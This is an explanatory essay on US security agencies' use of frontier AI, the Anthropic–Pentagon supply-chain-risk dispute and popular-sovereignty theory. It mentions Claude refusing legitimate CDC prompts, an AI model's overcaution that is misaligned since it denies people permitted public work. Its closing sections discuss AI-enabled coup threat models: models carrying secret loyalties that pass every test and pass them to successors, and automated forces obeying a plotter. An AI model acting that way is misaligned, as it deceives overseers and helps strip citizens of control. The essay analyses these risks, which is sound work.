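# Government use of frontier AI for national security and the question of popular sovereignty

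## Popular sovereignty and how security agencies came to use frontier AI

Popular sovereignty is the principle that a state's authority comes from its people, who can direct, limit and withdraw it. Since late 2024, US security agencies have adopted frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, for work ranging from formatting documents to processing intelligence. Some of the companies that build these models set conditions on their use, and the government wants those conditions removed. The dispute has revived the old question in political theory of how a people can keep control of power it has delegated.

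In *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad*, a column of 27 February 2026, Michael Froman asked whether the United States can be sovereign if a private company limits the government's access to the most powerful models. He also asked whether the people can remain sovereign if the government, to keep them safe, uses those models without restriction. Froman is president of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute, and a former US Trade Representative. He calls this a paradox. Lifting the company's limits resolves the first concern but adds to the second.

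However, "sovereign" means different things in the two questions. The first concerns state sovereignty, a state's supreme authority within its territory, including over private companies. The second concerns popular sovereignty, which is about the relation between the state and its citizens. Under an absolute monarch who can seize any workshop in the kingdom, there is state sovereignty but no popular sovereignty. Conversely, a people may choose laws that leave companies free to decide what they sell and on what terms, and Froman grants that American firms generally have that freedom. So a company that refuses a sale may frustrate the government without taking anything from the people. Whether it takes anything from them depends on what they have authorised the government to do, which is mostly what the classic texts on popular sovereignty discuss.

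### Authority on loan

In his *Second Treatise* (1689), John Locke argued for limited government from the premises that nobody has arbitrary power over his own life or anyone else's, and that nobody can hand over more power than he has. Since a legislature holds only the combined power of the members of society, he reasoned, it has no arbitrary power either and must rule through standing, published laws. He also reasoned from the same premise that legislators cannot transfer the power to make laws to others, because the people delegated it to them. Both sides of the current dispute over AI companies' limits on government use can invoke that rule. Critics of the limits can object that nobody elected the companies. Defenders can reply that a contract term binds a customer and is not a law, and that officials who stretch old statutes to cover new powers come closer to making law without a mandate.

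Locke held that the people keep a supreme power to remove or alter the legislature when it betrays its trust, but he qualified this heavily. The power becomes active only once a government has dissolved itself by its own breach, and no judge on earth has authority over both parties to decide when that has happened. He answered the objection that this doctrine invites constant rebellion by saying that people tolerate many mistakes and rebel only after a long series of abuses that all tend the same way. He also insisted that the right must cover prevention, writing that telling people to look after their liberty once their chains are on is mockery rather than relief. For any technology that might make a government harder to resist, this point about timing matters more than the right of revolution itself.

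Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in the chapter *Government in General* of *The Social Contract* (1762), gave the people a more active part, as the sovereign that makes the laws together. He described the government as a separate body that carries out those laws as the sovereign's agent, though people often confuse the two. Its rulers hold their power on commission, and the sovereign may limit, modify or take back that power whenever it likes. Rousseau added that a larger population needs a stronger government, but a stronger government gives its officials more temptation and more chances to abuse their power, so the people's means of controlling the government must grow with it. He was writing about population, but his reasoning doesn't depend on where the extra strength comes from, so it also applies to a government that becomes stronger by acquiring better software.

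In *What Is the Third Estate?* (1789), the French priest and politician Emmanuel Sieyès distinguished constituent power, by which a nation makes its constitution, from constituted power, which the constitution gives to legislatures and executives. Constitutional lawyers still use the distinction. In his account, a community too large to govern itself directly appoints some of its members to exercise part of the common will. It gives them only as much power as good order requires, and they hold that power in trust, so they cannot alter its limits. If officials gain an ability that nobody foresaw when the legislature wrote the limits, and decide for themselves that the old wording permits it, they are, on this view, at least close to setting the terms of their own mandate.

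In *Federalist No. 46* (1788), one of a series of newspaper essays defending the proposed US Constitution, James Madison wrote that ultimate authority resides in the people alone, and described the federal and state governments as their "agents and trustees". A week later, in *Federalist No. 51*, he wrote that dependence on the people is the primary control on a government, but that experience had shown the need for "auxiliary precautions". He meant separate branches, each with the means and the motive to resist the others.

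The same essay shows why popular sovereignty is not majority rule. A republic must guard against oppressive rulers and also protect one part of society from injustice by another, because a majority with a common interest will make a minority's rights insecure. If 60% of voters wanted the police to track the other 40%, that would not by itself make the tracking legitimate. Similarly, a programme that a legislature authorised openly and within the constitution does not become illegitimate because a poll finds most people against it. Madison considered protecting minorities through an authority independent of society, such as a hereditary ruler, but rejected the idea because that authority might as easily take the majority's side or turn on everyone. He preferred a society with so many interests that an unjust majority would seldom form. His worry about unelected guardians also applies to companies,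 however good their intentions.

### What citizens' control consists of

Peoples rarely make constitutions. Between those occasions, they control the state through a few ordinary mechanisms, starting with elections. Locke could imagine no greater breach of trust than an executive using public force, money and offices to corrupt representatives or to fix the voters' choice in advance, because the free choice of representatives protected everything else. Legislation turns the voters' choice into rules that officials know beforehand. Courts let a single person hold officials to those rules without waiting for a majority to care, and Locke argued that anyone with no judge to appeal to against a ruler had not really left the state of nature.

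The press is also needed, because the rest depend on it for information. One example is the pamphlet in which Sieyès set out constituent power. Columbia College's *The French Revolution* repeats a report that it sold 30,000 copies in three weeks in January 1789. Within six months, the deputies of the Third Estate, the commoners, had declared themselves a sovereign National Assembly.

These mechanisms make up much of what political scientists call democratic accountability, the duty of officials to explain their acts to voters, legislatures and courts that can sanction them. Accountability is narrower than popular sovereignty, because officials can account fully for their acts under laws that the people never had a real chance to shape. It is also the part of popular sovereignty that secrecy damages most directly, since nobody can sanction a decision they don't know about.

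The people a government needs in order to act can check it by refusing, even when the formal checks have failed. Madison listed refusal to co-operate with federal officers among the means by which the states and their citizens could stop an overreaching federal government. He estimated that in an armed conflict, the largest army the country could sustain, 25,000 to 30,000 men, would face a militia of nearly half a million. Those figures are long out of date, but his premise that a government needs a great many people to coerce a population, and that some of them may refuse, has held up better.

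How far soldiers and officials *should* refuse orders is less settled. Locke allowed an army to punish disobedience with death, even when the order was reckless, but he tied the commander's power to its purpose. A sergeant can order a soldier to march up to the mouth of a cannon, but cannot order him to hand over a penny. On this account, the duty to obey ends when an order no longer serves that purpose, and someone has to be present to recognize when that happens.

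### What a frontier model adds

Militaries used AI before frontier models existed. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) set a policy on AI in 2012 and in 2017 started Project Maven, a programme to bring AI into military work. Most systems of that period did one job each, such as finding objects in images. Frontier models can do many kinds of work and take instructions in ordinary language.

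A language model can summarise and sort documents whose wording an analyst didn't predict, whereas a conventional search finds the names or words the analyst enters. It can also hold a large body of material in its working memory and find connections within it, and it can operate other programs to carry out a task in steps. Scientific American's *How Anthropic's safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon* describes how quickly this last ability developed. When the AI company Anthropic first released models that could control a computer, in late 2024, they could barely operate a browser. By February 2026, its Claude Opus 4.6 could coordinate a team of agents (copies of a model that divide up a job and work in parallel) and, according to the company, its cheaper Sonnet 4.6 could fill in web forms about as well as a person.

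Scientific American draws a comparison with the bulk collection of telephone records that Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, exposed in 2013. The government defended the programme by arguing that records of who called whom, when and for how long did not have the same legal protection as the calls themselves. The debate then was about human analysts searching those records. Their time was a practical limit that no statute mentioned, because an agency could collect far more than its staff could examine. A model that reads and cross-references records at scale removes much of that limit without any change in the law. This is an inference from what commercial products can do, not an account of what any agency runs on its classified systems. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the magazine that language models also have plenty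 of "boring applications".

### How a company can limit the use of its model

Usage limits are restrictions that a company places on the use of its model, and it has two ways of imposing them.

The first way a company can limit the use of its model is by contract. The customer promises not to use the model for certain purposes, and if it breaks the promise, the company can complain, sue or end the service. But the company has to find out first, and on a classified network it may see very little. Scientific American doubts that anyone at Anthropic could say precisely where a model's analytical work there ends and targeting begins.

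The second way a developer can limit use is by training the model to refuse certain requests, which doesn't require anyone from the company to monitor them. But the model can respond only to the text it is given, and a request to match two lists of names may look the same whether it is for running a payroll or rounding people up. The developer can also train the model to stop refusing if a customer insists. A government that wants unrestricted use therefore has to ask for both a contract without the restrictive clause and a version of the model that will carry out its requests.

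Anthropic barred the Pentagon from using its AI for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Mass domestic surveillance means the bulk collection and analysis of information about a country's own residents without individual suspicion. Fully autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human decision. An unnamed senior official complained, in remarks first reported by Axios and quoted in Scientific American, that the restrictions leave a considerable grey area and that the Pentagon cannot workably negotiate each use separately. Peter Asaro, co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, told Scientific American that surveillance may really have become impossible to define, since almost any mass of data given to an AI fits the description. He said it was also possible that officials want the forbidden uses and would rather not say so.

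### Adoption in the United States

Google became the first AI company to set a limit on the Pentagon in 2018, when it announced that it would not renew its Project Maven contract after staff protested against the company's involvement. The department signed with Microsoft that autumn. Google's withdrawal deprived the Pentagon of a supplier but did not change who decided how the technology would be used.

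Frontier models reached classified systems in late 2024, when Anthropic made Claude available on a platform cleared up to the "secret" level and run by Palantir, a defence contractor. Scientific American reports that, by public accounts, Claude was the first large language model to operate inside such systems. On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (Axios, *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon*, 2025). Each award has a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025). MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quotes the announcement as saying that the purpose was to develop "agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas", so the department already wanted models that could act as well as answer questions.

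In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced GenAI.mil, a platform that gives Defense Department staff access to commercial AI models. He said they could use it to conduct research, format documents and analyse video or imagery. The department first contracted Google's Gemini for the platform, then OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. According to Scientific American, the three companies had agreed by February 2026 to loosen their safeguards on the Pentagon's unclassified systems, but their tools were not yet running on its classified systems.

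By then the department wanted the same terms everywhere, and a January 2026 Pentagon memo on AI had put the demand in writing. The terms were "all lawful uses," meaning that the government may use a model for anything the law does not forbid. Froman quotes the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, who called this a "simple, common-sense request" and said that no company would dictate how the department makes operational decisions. Anthropic answered that the law had not caught up with what AI can do. The two sides disagree less about who should rule than about whether existing law still expresses what the people decided, now that AI lets the government do so much more under the same laws. Froman points out that the United States has neither a regulatory framework nor a public consensus that would settle the question.

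In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give up its two limits. The Pentagon then ended its contract with the company and moved to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. That label bars a supplier's products from covered systems on security grounds. A federal judge blocked it in March.

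## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco issued an injunction that blocked only part of what the government had done. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, and only one of the designations was before her. The other stayed in force, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld it in September. The courts reached opposite conclusions partly because the statutes differ and partly because the judges disagreed about why the government had acted.

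Most of the known facts come from Lin's final ruling of 27 August, the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She treated them as undisputed, meaning that the government had offered no evidence against them. Several rest on sworn statements by Anthropic executives and have not been independently confirmed.

### The negotiations

The Pentagon had worked under Anthropic's two limits for about two years. From March 2025 it used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers. The usage policy allowed foreign-intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. During that period the department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Before March 2026, it recorded no concern that the company posed a supply chain risk.

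In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. Between 4 December and 4 March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Lin called the tone of these exchanges consistently respectful. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred.

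Amodei's case against autonomous weapons was mainly that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given how serious a mistake could be. He also had a technical worry about surveillance, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but there he also argued that the law had not kept up with AI. Better models should weaken the reliability argument but not the legal one, which puts a company in the position of judging whether legislation is good enough. Amodei told the department in January that his proposals were based on knowledge of how the models behave and did not second-guess how it conducted operations. That description fits the weapons limit better than the surveillance limit. Anthropic's case was also not purely technical, since it said that dropping the limits would contradict its values.

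### The ultimatum and the orders

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and every other agency. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, and compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

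Lin later treated the second threat as evidence that the first was not sincere, reasoning that the government would not declare a company essential to national security if it believed the company endangered national security. This argument is strong if the government feared sabotage, since nobody would force a suspected saboteur to supply military software. It is weaker if the government feared that Claude would decline lawful tasks, because an order to supply the model without restrictions would have addressed that fear directly.

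Anthropic refused on 26 February. In a public statement, Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He said the company could not "in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted.

President Trump replied on social media at 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He wrote that the company was trying to make the department "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and ordered the military's contractors, suppliers and partners not to do any commercial business with Anthropic. He appealed to popular sovereignty, writing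 that the president and the American people alone, "not unelected tech executives", would determine the destiny of the armed forces.

Agencies outside the dispute complied within days. The Treasury and the federal housing finance regulator announced they were ending their use of Anthropic's products. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected a request to authorise Claude, and State Department staff passed on instructions to cancel everything with the company. Anthropic told the court that more than a hundred business customers had contacted it with doubts about their association with the company. It also said the full measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, though it had an obvious interest in a high estimate.

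The formal paperwork came after the announcements. On 2 March Michael wrote a four-page risk memo that called Anthropic a hostile party and an unacceptable threat, and on 3 March Hegseth signed the designations. On the morning of 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and told him, "I think we are very close here." Lin found this email difficult to reconcile with the memo. On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all the department's systems within 180 days.

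### What the record says about Claude's conduct

Michael's most alarming claim was that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic's executives swore that this was impossible. They said that a model does not change once the department has deployed it, and that Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, switch it off or see what users type. To change anything, they said, Anthropic would have to train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers would test before approving. The government produced no evidence to the contrary and stopped pressing the claim. It argued instead that a future model might contain hidden changes that tests would miss, but conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier in itself than any other opaque AI model.

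Michael also wrote that Anthropic had demanded an approval role in operational decisions. He later explained that the company's leaders had said at a meeting on 4 December that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond its usage policy. Allowing exceptions would have loosened that policy, but the Pentagon understandably disliked the idea because a commander who needed an exception in an emergency would have had to wait for a company to answer.

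His memo also complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of Claude during a military operation. Press reports in the record identify the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The complaint was based on a remark that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a software vendor. The record does not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability or the legality or morality of using it. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection.

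There is less evidence of Claude refusing government requests than the argument over such refusals might suggest. In the Northern District of California's statement of facts, Judge Lin describes one episode, in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice or negligence or was unhappy with the result. She describes no refusal of a military or surveillance task.

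The appeals court gave the refusals more weight. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority noted that restrictions trained into Claude had kept it from performing tasks government users requested. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), objected that Anthropic had later resolved those problems. Both points are fair. The episode at the health agency shows that a developer's training can unintentionally interfere with legitimate public work. It provides little evidence about whether Claude Gov would fail in combat, because the agency wasn't using Claude Gov.

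### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth's designations rested on laws with similar wording. Congress wrote 10 U.S.C. 3252 because it worried in 2010 that a globalised technology industry exposed the Pentagon's systems to attack. The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" the system to degrade how it works. The secretary can exclude a supplier only from national security systems. He must first consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress.

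The other law, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and applies across federal procurement. It uses "any person" and "otherwise manipulate" where the older statute uses "an adversary" and "otherwise subvert". Most of the later legal argument depended on these differences in wording.

Challenges under the two statutes also go to different courts. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that a separate procurement law, 41 U.S.C. 1327, sends challenges under section 4713 directly to the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia (the D.C. Circuit). Anthropic could challenge the section 3252 designation in an ordinary civil suit, which it also used to challenge the president's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings. It filed both cases on 9 March, and neither court was reviewing the other's decisions.

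On 26 March Lin found that Anthropic would probably win on retaliation, due process and administrative law, and suspended the section 3252 designation and both public orders. Her injunction left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and to choose another supplier lawfully. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation, without considering the merits. The judges accepted that Anthropic faced some irreparable harm. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that they called it a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". They weighed this against the prospect of judges managing how the department obtains vital AI technology during an active war. They agreed to hear the case quickly, with argument on 19 May, and left the exclusion in place until then.

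### Lin's finding of retaliation

In August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She based her decision mainly on the First Amendment, which forbids the government to punish people for what they say. A company claiming retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

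Much of her evidence of motive came from the officials' own statements. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" to explain how a manageable negotiation had become an unacceptable threat. The timing was further evidence. For two years, including months of private bargaining, nobody in the department had recorded a concern about the supply chain. Hegseth raised one only after newspapers had reported the dispute, and the orders came the day after Amodei's public refusal.

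The government made the serious counterargument that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment, and that the measures came only after it refused a contract term. Lin replied that the government's lawyers now feared secret changes to the model whatever the contract allowed, so by their logic signing would not have protected the company. This reply seems weak, because on 24 February Hegseth had made the designation conditional on a refusal. Her account of two parallel tracks is more persuasive. Officials were negotiating by email and expected a deal when their superiors announced a public punishment, before anyone had made the findings the statute requires.

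Lin also asked whether the government had acted as a customer or as a sovereign. American courts give it more freedom to restrict speech when it chooses its employees and contractors than when it governs the public. The Pentagon could have stopped using Claude, as any customer might. But she viewed a ban across every agency, together with an order that private companies stop trading with Anthropic, as an exercise of sovereign power meant to make an example of the company. At the hearing, she asked whether the government could cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and its lawyer declined to answer yes or no.

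She also found that the government had damaged Anthropic's reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work without first telling it why or hearing its reply. She thought a hearing would have mattered, because the company could easily have corrected the mistake about its access to deployed models. She held that Anthropic was not the kind of "adversary" Congress meant in the statute, that Hegseth had no power to order the commercial boycott, and that the designation was arbitrary. She rejected only a broader claim that the president had violated the separation of powers, along with claims against some agencies that had done little or nothing to carry out the orders.

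The next day, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the administration, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. His objection applies more to the Pentagon's decision to stop using Claude, which Lin left in place, than to the wider penalties she struck down.

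### The appeals court on "manipulate"

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, which the D.C. Circuit decided on 25 September 2026. Judge Neomi Rao joined him, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic, from groups as different as retired military officers and Catholic theologians, and one, from Thayer, supported the government.

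Anthropic's main argument was that "otherwise manipulate" in section 4713 should be read in light of the list it ends, which begins with sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions. The company said the list showed that Congress had hostile acts in mind, and that a supplier which openly builds refusals into its product isn't committing one. Katsas disagreed, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. He reasoned that "manipulate" does not always imply bad intent, and that the definition depends on what a supplier does to a product's function, whatever its reasons. On this reading, Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks. *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), from the conservative news site RedState, quotes him calling this manipulation a "certainty" rather than a mere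 risk, and adding that the court had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions".

This reading let him leave Lin's ruling on the other statute standing. An "adversary" implies hostility, and "any person" doesn't.

Katsas wrote that because Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce its contractual restrictions through training, the department could reasonably worry that a critical defence system would "fail to engage" as expected. Lin had described the same restrictions as purely contractual, with no technical means of enforcement. These descriptions can both be true, because Anthropic cannot alter a model that the Pentagon is already running but decides how to train the next one. By the time of the ruling, the government had abandoned its claim about altering deployed models, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer noted, but the majority thought Anthropic's influence over training and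 updates was enough.

The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It found that the department had satisfied due process by promptly telling the company of its exclusion and the reasons, and by giving it a chance to contest them afterwards. On the speech claim, it found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a term the department considered essential, not for its views on AI policy. The two courts disagree about this motive, and Michael's memo contains some support for each view. He wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and rose further when it went to the press.

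Henderson thought the majority had applied the word "manipulate" far beyond its purpose. She read the statute in light of its history, which concerns hostile states tampering with products, and concluded that it did not cover an American company that openly enforces its own terms. MeriTalk quotes her warning that a contractor in Anthropic's position must now "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

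Her concern about breadth is hard to dismiss. Every major AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If that counts as manipulation, the definition covers all of them, and a secretary can choose which to exclude. The secretary must still find that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But the majority deferred to Hegseth on both points, even though the department could have let the contract end and bought from someone else. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body that had backed Anthropic in court, made a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), warning of uncertainty for contractors.

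The best argument for Katsas's position is that a soldier whose software stops working is in the same danger whether a saboteur or a conscientious engineer made it stop. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" in important operations. This risk is a good reason to test such a model carefully, or not to buy it. Katsas and Henderson disagree about whether it is also a reason to call the model's maker a security risk.

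### The rehearing petition and the removal of Claude

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had let the department act without any process beforehand and despite straightforward evidence of retaliation (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026). That claim is surprising, because the case produced the first major ruling on whether an AI company's safety training can make it a supply chain risk.

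By 20 November, the D.C. Circuit had not decided whether to grant the rehearing. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected it to do so because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. The government's appeal against Lin's March injunction is on hold, at both sides' request, until the D.C. Circuit case is over.

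Meanwhile, the Pentagon kept removing Claude. In September its chief technology officer said it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models and expected to finish by the end of the month, according to Constantin. The department has since said it no longer uses the company's products. Winning would let Anthropic compete for defence work again, but no court has suggested that the Pentagon must buy from it.

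In April, while the Pentagon was telling the D.C. Circuit that Anthropic was a security risk, White House officials were discussing with Amodei how they might work together on Mythos, the company's new model. According to news reports in the California record, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy it. Lin noted that the government offered no evidence to explain this.

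### How far one case goes

The dispute shows unusually clearly what can happen to a supplier that refuses the state. Hegseth could have just switched suppliers, since other companies were willing to sell and Anthropic had offered to help with the handover. He and the president went much further, and agencies across the government followed within days, before anyone had completed the formal findings. Other suppliers could see the risk of refusing, and several trade associations told Lin that their members feared the same treatment.

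The courts restrained the government. Litigation showed that the claim about mid-operation sabotage was unfounded, and Lin's injunction halted the wider boycott within a month. But the judges deferred most when delay helped the government. The D.C. Circuit declined to intervene in April, which left the Pentagon free to spend the next five months replacing Claude. By the time the court ruled on the merits, the Pentagon's move away from Claude was nearly settled.

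The record cannot show whether mass surveillance or autonomous killing would have followed if Anthropic had signed. Officials would have demanded unrestricted terms whether they planned such uses or simply didn't want to ask a supplier's permission. Neither court had to decide which motive the officials had, or whether the uses Anthropic feared would be lawful. Settling these questions would take evidence of what agencies do with the models they have obtained on the terms Anthropic refused.

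The dispute is also a single case, under one administration, involving a company rich enough to sue in two courts at once. A supplier that gave in privately would have left no public record like the one Lin used, so we can't tell from this case how often the threat alone makes a supplier give in.

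## Theory: how unrestricted use could weaken citizens' control

Anthropic refused "all lawful uses" partly because it expected unrestricted use of frontier models to give the government powers over citizens that the law doesn't yet account for. Neither court had to test that prediction. Writers on AI have described four ways this could happen. Models make surveillance less expensive. They can do the work of officials and soldiers who might have refused an order. They may reduce a state's need for its citizens' labour and taxes, and they give a government new means of persuading the public. Officials could produce any of these effects without planning a tyranny, by adopting models for ordinary reasons such as saving money.

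### The cost of watching

Governments often have legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, that cheap AI labour would make it much easier for leaders to use those powers fully, and so to expand surveillance and enforce laws selectively against political opponents. The argument holds only if a shortage of labour has limited surveillance at least as much as the law has, and if AI now supplies that labour cheaply.

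Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an interview podcast, gave a cost estimate for the second premise in his Dwarkesh Podcast essay about the Anthropic dispute, *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026). He assumed that the United States has 100 million surveillance cameras and that a model processes one frame from each camera every ten seconds, or about 3.15 million frames per camera per year. He also assumed that each frame uses 1,000 tokens (the units in which models process text and images and companies charge for it) and that a million tokens cost $0.10. Processing the footage would then cost about $315 per camera per year, or $31.5 billion for all the cameras, which Patel rounds to $30 billion.

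The number of cameras is uncertain, though it isn't the most important assumption. A court brief by employees of OpenAI and Google, quoted in the forum post *I want the deal that the US government got*, gives about 70 million for 2018, which would lower the cost to $22 billion. With either number, human watchers would cost far more. If one person could follow 20 screens, watching 100 million cameras around the clock would take about 24 million full-time workers.

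Patel also assumed that a given level of AI ability becomes ten times cheaper each year, so his bill would fall to $3 billion after one year and $300 million after two. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI compared the prices of models that reached the same scores on standard tests and found falls of between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and score. Tenfold is near the cautious end of that range. However, Epoch measured how well models answer questions, which may be a poor guide to how well they recognise people in poor footage. Many of those declines also began at prices much higher than ten cents per million tokens, which has less room to fall. Slower progress would mainly delay the result. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold a year. If the cost of running models fell only that fast, Patel's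 bill would reach $300 million in a little over four years.

A better objection is that Patel counted only the cost of reading the images, which may be low. Cameras in shops, car parks and stations have many different owners, and a government would need to get their consent, buy access or obtain a legal order before a model could process the video. It would then have to move the video to a data centre and store it. Patel's estimate also leaves out errors. The cameras would produce 864 billion frames a day, so a model that wrongly flagged one frame in a million would raise 864,000 false alarms daily. If each took a minute to check, an agency would need about 1,800 reviewers, which a large government could afford. At one error in a thousand frames, it would need 1.8 million, and the system would be useless or, if nobody checked the alarms, dangerous to the people it flagged.

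A government could spend far less by monitoring only some cameras. A city that already controls 10,000 of them would pay about $3 million a year at Patel's price. Text is cheaper still. Suppose an agency received 10,000 tokens of new records, roughly 7,500 words, every day about each of 340 million residents. The same model could read all of it for about $124 million a year. For records that an agency already holds, or can buy from data brokers through gaps in surveillance law, the cost of reading is no longer the main barrier, so any remaining limit has to come from law or policy.

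Cheap surveillance threatens citizens' control only if a government can use what it learns against them. The most direct way is selective enforcement. Most people break some minor rule, so an agency that can detect every violation can choose whom to charge. A chilling effect, in which people avoid lawful speech or reading because they believe they are being watched, can occur without any charges. The same surveillance would help police find a kidnapped child, so banning it entirely would also do harm.

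### People who can refuse

Madison expected people to refuse to co-operate with a government that overreached. Such refusals give citizens some protection even when few of them are brave. Suppose a leader gives an unlawful order that takes 100 people to carry out, and each independently has a 3% chance of refusing. The chance that all of them comply is 0.97^100, or about 5%. If software does most of the work and the order needs only five people, the chance rises to about 86%, even though each person is as likely to refuse as before.

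The numbers are only illustrative, and assuming independence makes refusal look more likely than it is, because officials and soldiers take cues from one another. If the 100 people served in ten units, and each unit decided as one with the same 3% chance of refusing, all 100 would comply about 74% of the time.

Copies of a single model are close to the extreme case, in which everyone makes the same decision. They have the same training, so if one copy complies with a request, the rest usually will too. A hundred copies may therefore offer little more protection than one official with a 3% chance of refusing. Models answer with some randomness, so one copy might refuse where another complies, but whoever gives the order can run it again or reword it. A copy on a closed network also can't contact a journalist. Davidson and colleagues point out that even AI systems with different instructions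 and extra training for different jobs might derive from one underlying model.

*Liberty by Design*, an essay on automated institutions, claims that most soldiers would never fire on civilians, even under a direct order. Historical evidence would have to settle that, but the argument here requires only that some people would refuse and that a leader can't be sure in advance who they are.

*AI-Enabled Coups* extends the argument to the seizure of a whole state and identifies three risk factors. The first is that an AI workforce could be loyal to a single leader. For example, a military might buy robots in a crisis and train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first when the two conflict. The second is that a model could have a secret loyalty, serving someone outside the chain of command while passing every test. Once AI systems do most of the work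 of building new ones, each generation could pass this loyalty on to the next. The third is that a few officials or executives could have exclusive access to the best systems for planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. These factors reinforce one another, since a leader with exclusive access to a highly capable system could ask it how to get loyal systems into the army.

Small groups have seized power without AI. Davidson and colleagues cite a 1967 coup in Dahomey, in which 60 troops overthrew the president, and a 1981 coup in Ghana carried out by only ten soldiers. Those coups worked because the rest of the armed forces stood aside. In mature democracies, by contrast, soldiers stay loyal to the institutions and expect others to do the same, so a plotter has to fear everyone who isn't in the plot. Automated forces could remove that fear if they obeyed the plotter or merely failed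 to intervene.

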